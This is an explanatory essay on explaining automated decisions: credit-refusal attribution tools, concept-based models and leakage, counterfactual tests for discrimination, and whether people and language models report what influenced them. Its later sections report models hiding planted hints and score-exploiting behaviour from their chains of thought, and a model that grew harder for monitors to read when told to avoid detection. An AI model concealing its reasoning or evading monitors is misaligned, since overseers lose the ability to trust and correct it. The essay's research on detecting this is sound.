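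The researchers chose 3,000 people whom the XGBoost model would have refused because it put their risk of default above 10 per cent. Five companies then used their own tools to name the four inputs that drove each refusal. The researchers added four versions of the free tools SHAP and LIME to the comparison. They kept the companies' individual results anonymous.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers tested the four named inputs in two ways. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for those inputs, whatever the person's other details. If the model would have accepted the neighbour, something other than the four inputs must have contributed to the refusal. In the change test, they altered the four inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests on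 randomly chosen inputs.

The neighbour test resembles sufficiency, since it keeps the named facts and lets the rest vary. The change test resembles comprehensiveness.

### Which tools named inputs that mattered

The best group of tools used SHAP and chose the four inputs that raised the applicant's risk the most. The table gives the average results for this group and for LIME.

| Four inputs chosen by | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Approved after changes, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
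|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Chance | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool scores low on the neighbour test and high on the change test. On the complex models, SHAP did well and LIME did not do much better than chance. LIME's worst result on the neighbour test, 42 per cent, was worse than chance.

On the logistic regression, SHAP scored better than LIME on the neighbour test but worse on the change test. Shanklin and colleagues built an artificial example in which the best-scoring explanation depended on the test, and the same thing happened here with real credit records.

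Two of the entries that used SHAP ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored whether they were positive or negative, which made a large difference to the results. If recent late payments add 6 points to an applicant's risk, heavy card use adds 4, and a long credit history takes off 9, this method ranks the long history first, although it helped the applicant. For these two entries, the averages imply that roughly a fifth of the neighbours would have been accepted on the complex models, compared with 4 per cent for the other entries that used SHAP.

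Two of LIME's three entries ranked inputs by size in the same way, so some of LIME's poor performance may come from the ranking.

The researchers also compared each named input with the input most closely correlated with it. Changing the inputs named by the best SHAP group always lowered the predicted risk more than changing their correlates did. This is good evidence that these tools were not attributing predictions to inputs the model doesn't use, as conditional Shapley values can.

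Even so, the best tools explained only part of most refusals. Changing the four inputs they identified lowered the complex models' predicted risk by about 4 percentage points on average, and seven out of eight applicants would still have been refused. Some of these applicants had a predicted risk far above the 10 per cent limit. The models also relied on hundreds of inputs, so a list of four leaves out many that affected the prediction.

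The best tools also often gave different lists. On the complex models, two tools from the SHAP group agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four inputs. Some inputs carry similar information, such as payments 30 and 60 days late. To allow for this, Blattner and colleagues sorted the inputs into 14 types, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, which raised the agreement to about 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 only with four very broad categories, such as "mortgage" and "credit card". These figures only partly support their conclusion that most of the disagreement disappears once one allows for similar inputs. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send the same applicant noticeably different reasons, and Regulation B would allow it.

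These results show that some tools do much better than chance, but not that any tool found the four most important inputs. The credit agency also required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so nobody could test whether the tools' output would make a sensible notice.

The evaluation is more than three years old, and the credit records it used are much older. Generative AI has since become more common in finance, and a good SHAP result on a table of credit records is weak evidence of how SHAP would perform on a language model that reads bank statements.

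### Reasons for a refusal and advice about the next application

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan objected in 2020 that a list of reasons implies people can act on each factor and change it without affecting the others, which is not always true. An applicant with a short credit history can only wait. One who pays off a credit card with a personal loan would improve one input but worsen another.

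Blattner and colleagues tested something close to this by asking companies to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. They told the companies which inputs could change in that time and how much those inputs usually changed.

For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of eight changes per person, which would have reversed 80 per cent of the refusals. For XGBoost, they proposed an average of 62 changes, which would have reversed 36 per cent. For the large neural network, they proposed an average of 137 changes, which would have reversed 27 per cent. One tool raised these averages. It reversed 98 per cent of the XGBoost refusals, but needed 235 changes per person to do so.

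Shorter lists could be just as impractical. One tool reversed each of the logistic regression's refusals with four changes, but about half of those changes were larger than any seen in a year of real records.

The reasons for a refusal were also poor advice about how to reverse it. For the complex models, a company's four reasons and its proposed changes typically shared one input, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. Some of this was unavoidable, because the researchers chose refused applicants at random and many may have had no realistic way to qualify within a year. But the objection seems right about advice. A lender that wants to tell people how to qualify should search separately for the changes they would need to make, and account for inputs that change together.

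### Finding discrimination and mistakes

The reply to Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan is that giving advice is only one purpose of the notices. The CFPB also said they help detect discrimination and let people correct lenders' mistakes, neither of which requires applicants to change anything about their lives.

The reply is weaker for discrimination, since one applicant's notice cannot reveal a pattern, but a lender can use the same tools on all its applicants. Blattner and colleagues found that some tools could identify inputs behind much of the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. However, removing a few of those inputs did not significantly reduce the gap and made the models less accurate. Automated methods that searched for a fairer model from the start did better.

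The reply is much stronger when the file contains a mistake. If the missed payment in A's file belongs to someone else, A only has to get the record corrected, and it doesn't matter whether A could have done anything differently.

A complex model can still hide a mistake of this kind, because one record may feed several inputs. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk at 12 per cent and the limit is 10. A single missed payment feeds five inputs, such as the number of late payments and the time since the last one, and each adds 0.6 points to the risk. Four unrelated inputs add 1 point each. A tool that ranks inputs one by one would list those four, and the notice would not mention the missed payment. Yet deleting the missed payment would remove the points added by all five inputs, lower the risk to 9 per cent and get the applicant the loan.

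If the tool grouped the five inputs, the missed payment would count for 3 points and come first. Blattner and colleagues think grouping inputs could bring large benefits, although they did not focus on testing it. To help find mistakes, inputs should be grouped by the records they come from in the applicant's file, so that everything calculated from one missed payment stays together. An explanation system would then need to know how the lender calculates each input from the file, which it cannot learn by querying the model.

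## Whether a model's variables can be put into the law's terms

The tools that explain credit refusals work with inputs that already have names. Many other decision models use pixels, sensor readings or thousands of medical codes, but legal questions will still concern age, race or a child's interests. Doshi-Velez and Kortz call converting a model's inputs into such terms a key technical challenge.

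People convert raw details into concepts without noticing. A driver sees a tree rather than patches of green, and a doctor uses the word "sepsis" for a collection of symptoms and test results. A model that takes tens of thousands of variables about a patient as input has no such terms for them until someone supplies them.

### Terms known before a dispute and terms that arise in one

If a statute lists the terms in advance, a company can collect labelled examples and train its system before it makes any decisions. The Harvard group expects few difficulties, because companies already adapt to new legal standards. Researchers have also built several algorithms that identify people with diabetes from their medical records.

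Lawsuits are harder because the relevant terms often emerge only after the decision. Suppose A's lender replaces its formula with a neural network that reads bank statements, and the network rejects A's application after A spends a month in hospital. A sues, claiming that the network marks people down for signs of illness. If a loan officer had made the decision, A's lawyer could ask whether the hospital bills had worried him, and he could answer at once, though perhaps inaccurately. Getting an answer from the network would require new training data, and the lender never recorded which applicants had been ill.

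The group's first remedy is to keep the records that any explanation needs. With those records, the lender might be able to train a system to recognise the missing term quickly. Otherwise, the two sides could agree on a substitute, perhaps with a third party's help. Payments to hospitals and pharmacies could stand in for illness, although they would miss people whose insurer pays and include people who buy shampoo at a pharmacy. If the lender kept no records, a court could draw an inference against it or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping. That might win A the case, but A still wouldn't learn why the network refused the loan.

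### Proxies and the need to measure protected characteristics

A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for a characteristic the model was not given. The group warns that AI systems can easily reconstruct age, gender or social status from shopping patterns, so it is unsafe to assume that they could not have used a characteristic they were not given. People often make that assumption about a loan officer who never learned an applicant's race.

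Suppose 80 of a lender's 100 female applicants and 20 of its 100 male applicants use a certain shop, and the model takes off 5 points for shopping there. Women lose 4 points on average and men lose 1. A lender that never recorded anyone's sex would see only that half of its applicants lose 5 points.

The group therefore concludes that companies must measure any characteristic whose use they want to rule out, and that the law must let them. It would allow companies to use this data only to check the model. Otherwise, even after the model had passed its test, an employee could discriminate by combining an applicant's race with the model's recommendation. El Kacemi and colleagues also conclude that fairness must be measured directly rather than judged from explanations.

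The law makes such measurement difficult. Regulation B generally forbids American lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. In Europe, the GDPR restricts the use of data about race, health and religion much more tightly than data about age or sex. The AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may use the restricted data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, and they must limit access to the restricted data and delete them afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Because the exception is for detecting and correcting bias, it would not obviously cover explaining a decision to one applicant.

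### Finding a concept inside a trained model

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to look for a concept in a model not trained to recognise it. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, for example, an analyst collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random ones. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations (the numbers it computes internally) at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the activations from the striped photographs.

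The next step is to measure how the network's zebra score responds when the activations move slightly in that direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

Here *f(x)* is the set of activations for photograph *x*, and *∇h* is the rate at which the zebra score changes with each activation. With two activations, *v* might be (0.6, 0.8). If the rates for one zebra photograph are 2 and −1, the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more stripiness raises the score. For another photograph with rates of 1 and −2, the sensitivity is −1.0. The method reports the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. This figure ignores the size of each effect, so 100 tiny positive effects out of 100 would give 1.

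Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and discard a concept unless its results consistently differ from 0.5.

They tested the method on networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were sometimes wrong. They then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy, which showed roughly whether it had relied on the picture or the words. The concept scores closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at maps of the influential pixels identified the more important concept only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

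In widely used image networks, the method showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. The method can therefore help people find proxies. It also makes terms that arise after a decision less of a problem than the Harvard group feared. For one label, 30 photographs of each concept were enough. A's lawyers could similarly collect bank statements from people who had been ill and look for a matching direction in the lender's network, if the lender had kept the version used in A's case.

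They would get a less certain answer than they might want, though. The published score describes a whole class of cases. The sensitivity for A alone describes the effect of a very small change, so it does not show whether A would have got the loan. The network may also have no clear direction for illness.

### Deciding from named concepts alone

A concept bottleneck model avoids searching for concepts by building them in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the design to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. The first stage predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The second stage predicts the grade from those ten numbers alone:

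$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct the model's number for bone spurs and see whether the grade changes. This answers, in a doctor's own terms, the Harvard group's question of whether changing a factor would have changed the decision.

Koh and colleagues also used the design to identify 200 bird species from 112 features, such as wing colour. The stages can be trained separately or together, and the results differed:

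| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. Correcting two concepts lowered the error on the x-rays to about 0.3. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the concepts afterwards from the ordinary network's activations, they got about 9 per cent of the bird features wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. This supports the group's view that it is better to know the terms in advance.

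### Information that leaks through the concepts

These models may still use information that their concepts don't name. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark, Doshi-Velez and colleagues had a model decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Its only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the data contained no fours or fives. The concepts should have been useless, giving 50 per cent accuracy, but the model reached 69 per cent.

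It could do this because each concept was a probability rather than a yes or no. A seven and an eight both get low but slightly different probabilities of being a four, and the second stage can learn from the difference. A lender's model could do something similar with a concept called "steady job". If it tended to give 0.91 to men with steady jobs and 0.93 to women with steady jobs, the second stage could treat them differently, and the explanation would include only the job.

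In another experiment, the right answer depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of the facts. Someone who knew just those two could rank a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5 per cent of the time. The model did so 99.9 per cent of the time, so information about the third fact must have passed through the concepts for the other two.

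Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat c\,;y)>I(c\,;y)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's version of a concept, *ĉ*, reveals more about the outcome *y* than the true concept *c* does. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may hide signs of this in its number for the tumour. A doctor who corrects the number could then erase the hidden information and change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

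The obvious way to prevent leakage is to round every concept to yes or no and train the stages separately. Parisini and colleagues say such models have no leakage by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about the data.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list may be too inaccurate to use. With suitable training, a model can use information outside the list and still respond properly when someone corrects a concept. This is a good argument for a doctor who wants accurate predictions, but it is less persuasive for a lender that has to state its principal reasons, because the extra information might be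 one of them.

Software can now propose the concepts, which saves the cost of labelling. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concepts miss some relevant information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained four designs on such concepts and measured how much extra information about the outcome leaked through. The basic bottleneck scored 0.052 and the worst design 0.108. One design scored only 0.002, but it predicted the outcome from the image instead of its concepts, so there was little reason for anything to leak. A low leakage score therefore does not show that a model decides from its concepts.

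A discovered concept also needs a name, and the name may not fit. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that a model can predict a concept accurately even if the concept lacks its ordinary meaning. For a legal term such as "disability", someone would have to check the concept against cases that people had labelled.

### A system that reads faces

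The Harvard group asks how anyone could show that a face-scanning security system does not discriminate by gender. An examiner would need a second face that differed from the first only in gender.

Suppose an office camera scores visitors' faces, and guards stop anyone with a high score. To test whether gender affects the score, the examiner can use image software to turn a man's photograph into a woman's, but the software may also lengthen his hair and add make-up. If the score rises, any of these changes could be the cause. The examiner could make them one at a time, but would then have to decide which ones count as changes of gender.

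The examiner could use a concept activation vector to test for gender without editing faces. This would involve collecting photographs of men and women matched for age, lighting and hair length, finding the direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups, and measuring how the score changes along it. A strong, consistent change would be good evidence that the system uses gender or something close to it. A weak change would not show that the system ignores gender, because it might represent gender at another layer or in a pattern that no single direction captures.

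The office could instead rebuild the system to decide using a few yes-or-no concepts, such as "wearing a staff badge" and "face covered". That would give gender fewer ways to influence decisions indirectly, but "face covered" could still be a proxy for sex or religion.

Counting how often the system stops men and women who are entitled to enter would also show whether it makes more mistakes with one gender, though not why. Together, these tests could detect the use of gender more easily than they could rule it out. But nobody can prove that a human guard ignores gender either, and the group asks only for a similar standard.

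### Whether anyone can change only race or sex

Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, argue that the examiner's difficulty in deciding what counts as gender extends beyond image software. As in *Bostock*, American courts often ask what would have happened if only a person's race or sex had been different. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which Phenomenal World (2019) quotes, the court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same".

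*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. The gap arose because more women applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws one arrow from sex directly to admission, which he treats as intentional discrimination, and another from sex to choice of department, which leads in turn to admission. Separating the two effects requires being able to change an applicant's sex while keeping their choice of department fixed.

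Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a bodily trait that causes everything else. They think many of its supposed effects, including the expectations and roles that go with it, are part of what sex is as a social status. A test that removes all of these and changes only the trait no longer concerns what makes sex discrimination wrong. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann concludes that counterfactuals cannot detect discrimination without an account of what the category means socially and a moral theory of what fair treatment requires.

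A common reply is that the cause is the decision-maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change. In one experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this reply as the predominant view among researchers who study causation, but question whether an effect of perceived race is the same thing as disparate treatment. The reply suits some models better than others. Oak Bank's model has a separate step that estimates whether an applicant is a woman, and an examiner with access to that step could change only that estimate. Elm Bank's model has no such step.

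In another reply, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) compares race to the colour red. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red, since crimson is one way of being red. Similarly, race consists of more specific features and social relations, and changing someone's race means changing some of those. The test still works, but the examiner must first state which features make up race and which are separate from it.

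That choice can decide a case. Suppose a hiring model rejects a Black applicant for scoring 4 points too low. A name more typical of white applicants would add 2 points, a different university 1 and a different postcode 3. If race includes the name and the university, changing the applicant's race adds 3 points and the applicant still fails, so race did not determine the result. If race also includes the postcode, the change adds 6 points and the applicant passes, so race did determine the result.

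Mossé and colleagues accept that their method cannot settle this choice, which needs moral judgement and evidence about society. But the method does make the disagreement explicit. A regulator could publish its list of features before any dispute, so that companies and applicants would know which changes should not alter a model's decision.

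## Whether people and language models report what moved them

A language model, like a loan officer, can give reasons for a decision in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate its inputs into the law's terms. But the reasons either one gives may be clear, relevant and lawful without being what produced the decision.

Researchers test whether people and language models report what influenced their answers in much the same way. They introduce something that will change some of the answers, then count how often the reasons given mention it.

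### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it.

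In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the share of intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

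When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson checked these reports with a ratio:

$$\text{awareness ratio}=\frac{\text{students who reported an influence}}{\text{target answers with the cue}-\text{target answers without it}}$$

Suppose 20 of 100 students who saw the cue say "Tide", and so do 10 of 100 who did not see it. The cue then accounts for about 10 answers. If 5 students report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influences is 50 per cent. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some words, far more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected, so even a student who said yes may have been guessing.

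People also named causes that had no effect. Some students read a passage from a novel that described a baby's messy crib, and 86 per cent of them said the description had increased the passage's emotional impact. Removing the description made no detectable difference. Students who read the passage without it predicted that including it would have much the same effect that the others reported.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely as an outsider would, by choosing a cause that seems plausible. Such explanations will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A loan officer who refuses someone with enormous debts will probably cite the debts, and be correct. The officer could be wrong if the real cause were something they would not expect to matter. In one experiment, people watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent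 and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less, although their dislike of him had actually made the accent irritating. An employer who made this mistake about a job applicant would sincerely give a reason that was wrong and possibly unlawful.

The studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said "Tide" and gave its fame as the reason may have been right about the larger cause, with the word pair having only a smaller influence. Other psychologists objected to some of the statistical tests in this line of research and argued that people do sometimes know why they acted.

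*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings experiment does not show that introspection is untrustworthy, because it tested whether people knew the psychological causes of their decision-making, which is different from introspecting on the process itself. This may well be a sound defense of introspection, but it does little to help a refused applicant, who wants to know the causes.

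### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly switched the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many people failed to notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they remarked that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme had continued its work.

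How often people notice a switch depends heavily on the task. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34 per cent of the switches when the faces were neutral and 18 per cent when they were sad. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that 88 people noticed about 40 per cent of the changes to ratings they had given. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people made the kind of choice a witness makes at a line-up, and noticed 19 per cent of the switches at once and 61 per cent at some point, mostly in retrospect.

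*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a recent critique, argues that many participants are not blind to the switch. It uses pupil measurements as evidence that some detect the switch but don't report it. Others may remember their first choice only weakly, so they accept the new one and find reasons for it. The critique makes choice blindness less remarkable, but an explanation is no more useful to an applicant if the person giving it noticed the switch and said nothing than if they didn't notice.

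### Planting hints in a model's questions

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have planted hints to test whether it is one.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to questions for earlier language models. Some cues attributed an answer to an expert, and others were patterns in the position of the right answer, similar to the position effect in the stockings study. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

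In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. In a further test, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

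Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought had relied on the hint. By this measure, the share of honest accounts was 69.7 per cent overall and ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56 and 81 per cent.

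These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 was in both and scored 75 per cent in the later one. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which looked first for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models, and found that the definition matters a great deal.

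| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to one judge model | Acknowledged, according to the word-search method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

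The expert's opinion is the clearest example of the problem. A chain of thought might include a professor's preference for answer B, then a statement that the model will work the problem out independently, and end with B. The word search counts this account as honest because it contains "professor", but a judge looking for reliance on the professor may not. A lender could therefore describe the same model as disclosing an expert's influence about half the time or nearly always, depending on which method it chose.

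According to the judge model's figures, the reasoning was least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge something improper. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This is a problem for ordinary office decisions, because a file rarely contains improper information but often contains a colleague's opinion or last year's refusal.

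### What a missing hint proves

Final answers are even less informative than chains of thought. Using keywords alone, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young's inference that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement seems too strong, because nobody had asked the models to list their influences and there was little reason to include them in a short answer to an exam question. But the gap matters whatever its cause, because a refused applicant normally receives only the final text.

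*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the whole test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A short text has to leave out most of what happened in a large network, but the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer. The paper also warns that a text can mention a hint that had no influence on the reasoning. Its experiments used three fairly small models, but the paper is right that leaving out a hint makes an account incomplete without proving the rest of it false.

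However, some legal duties concern this kind of incompleteness. US credit law does not let a lender omit a principal reason for a refusal. If the model would have approved the loan without a colleague's note in the file, a notice that mentions only the applicant's debts is inadequate, even if the debts mattered too.

The figures do not show that models report their influences better than people do, even though none of the shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings. A sentence saying that a professor favours B is much easier to notice than a position on a table. A chain of thought also comes before the answer, while Nisbett and Wilson questioned people afterwards and allowed that they might do better if interrupted while deciding. The model's final text is the fairer comparison, though only the shoppers were asked why.

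Researchers can give the same model the same question with and without the hint, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate from group averages how many students the cue had influenced. Young's count may still include some answers that changed for another reason and happened to match the hint.

### An addition by another method

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and used the model's activations to trace how it reached its answer, 95. One process estimated the size of the total while another calculated the last digit, 5, and the model combined the two results. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

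The schoolbook account has behavioural faithfulness, because it predicts the model's answer to any sum the model gets right, but it lacks computational faithfulness. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would also predict that a person would give this kind of answer, a standard explanation of how people add. The model had learned from a great deal of text in which people explain addition this way, and none of that text describes the model's own calculation.

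One sum is little evidence of how often this happens, but nobody could have told from the text alone that the model had used another method.

### A chain of thought that reveals less

AI companies also rely on chains of thought to detect bad behaviour by models. They have monitors, usually other AI systems, read the text for signs of it. The text doesn't have to be completely faithful for this, because a monitor can be useful if the text merely tends to reveal bad behaviour.

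OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI said these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It also said developers need ways to check a model besides reading its chain of thought.

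These tests suggest that chains of thought will not necessarily become more informative as models improve, though they were not designed to measure how well Astra would explain a loan refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's looped design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, also alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

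### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine if people are often wrong about their own reasons. They worried that regulators overestimated how transparent people are and so held automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. When people justify an action, they cite beliefs, aims and reasons, not events in their brains. Zerilli and his colleagues thought explanations of automated decisions should generally take the same form and leave out the system's internal design.

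According to Peters's *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Zerilli later proposed judging such explanations by whether they predict a system's outputs at least as accurately as people's stated reasons predict their decisions. This test of behavioural faithfulness fits the Harvard group's view that people and machines should meet a similar standard. Peters knew of no study that had directly compared the two kinds of explanation.

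Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. The experiments make the first premise plausible for some decisions but don't establish it. The second premise is weaker, because a hospital that found its new thermometers were as inaccurate as its old ones would still have good reason to want better ones, particularly if they cost little more.

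Defenders of a double standard also appeal to cost and control, since engineers can redesign a model or make it record more but can't do the same to a loan officer. They add that some failures can't be understood without knowing the system's design. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led its control software to push the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would leave out what investigators most needed to know, that the system depended on a single sensor.

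Someone refused a loan usually needs to know less about a system's design than a crash investigator does. The better argument for asking more of a lender that uses a model is that, as Kleinberg and colleagues noted, the lender can rerun a model on altered facts but cannot rerun a loan officer. That supports requiring the lender to run the test and keep the records, but not to give a complete account of the model's calculations.

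### What people offer besides introspection

Peters thinks the comparison misses that people tend to act on the reasons they have given. In follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, people who had explained why they "chose" the switched face then chose that face when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. Many accepted the false answer, and the change in their views could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

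A reason can therefore be false when someone gives it and become true later, because the person has committed to it and others will criticise any inconsistency. Peters describes a system whose predictions of reoffending depend on ethnicity, but whose separate explainer gives age as the reason. The explainer has no effect on the system, so its explanation will stay wrong until a programmer fixes it. A person who had given age as the reason might start to rely on age.

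This makes people more predictable, which helps the next applicant. It does less for an applicant already refused for a reason other than the one given, and the experiments could equally show how easily a false explanation becomes entrenched. The evidence also comes from people's judgments about faces and political opinions, not from officials deciding hundreds of cases.

The contrast is less sharp for a language model that writes its reasons before deciding, because that text is then part of the input it uses to produce the decision. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. The text's effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. Any influence the text has normally ends with the case, because the model will not have the reason when the next applicant applies unless the lender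 stores it and supplies it again.

People also work under institutions that check them. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer, compare his answers with his emails and ask why he approved a similar applicant the week before. He risks his job if he lies, and his employer may have to pay damages. These checks work better against dishonesty than against sincere mistakes. A shopper who insisted that the right-hand stockings had a finer weave would have been convincing under questioning. The pattern of choices across 52 people exposed the mistake.

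Professional training is another safeguard. Peters argues that the quick intuitions of doctors and judges may come from norms they once learned deliberately and their profession has examined, even if they can no longer state those norms. He concedes that people absorb stereotypes in the same way. A bank can train its officers in shared norms and a developer can train a model on written policies, but in both cases somebody has to check the decisions to find out whether the training worked.

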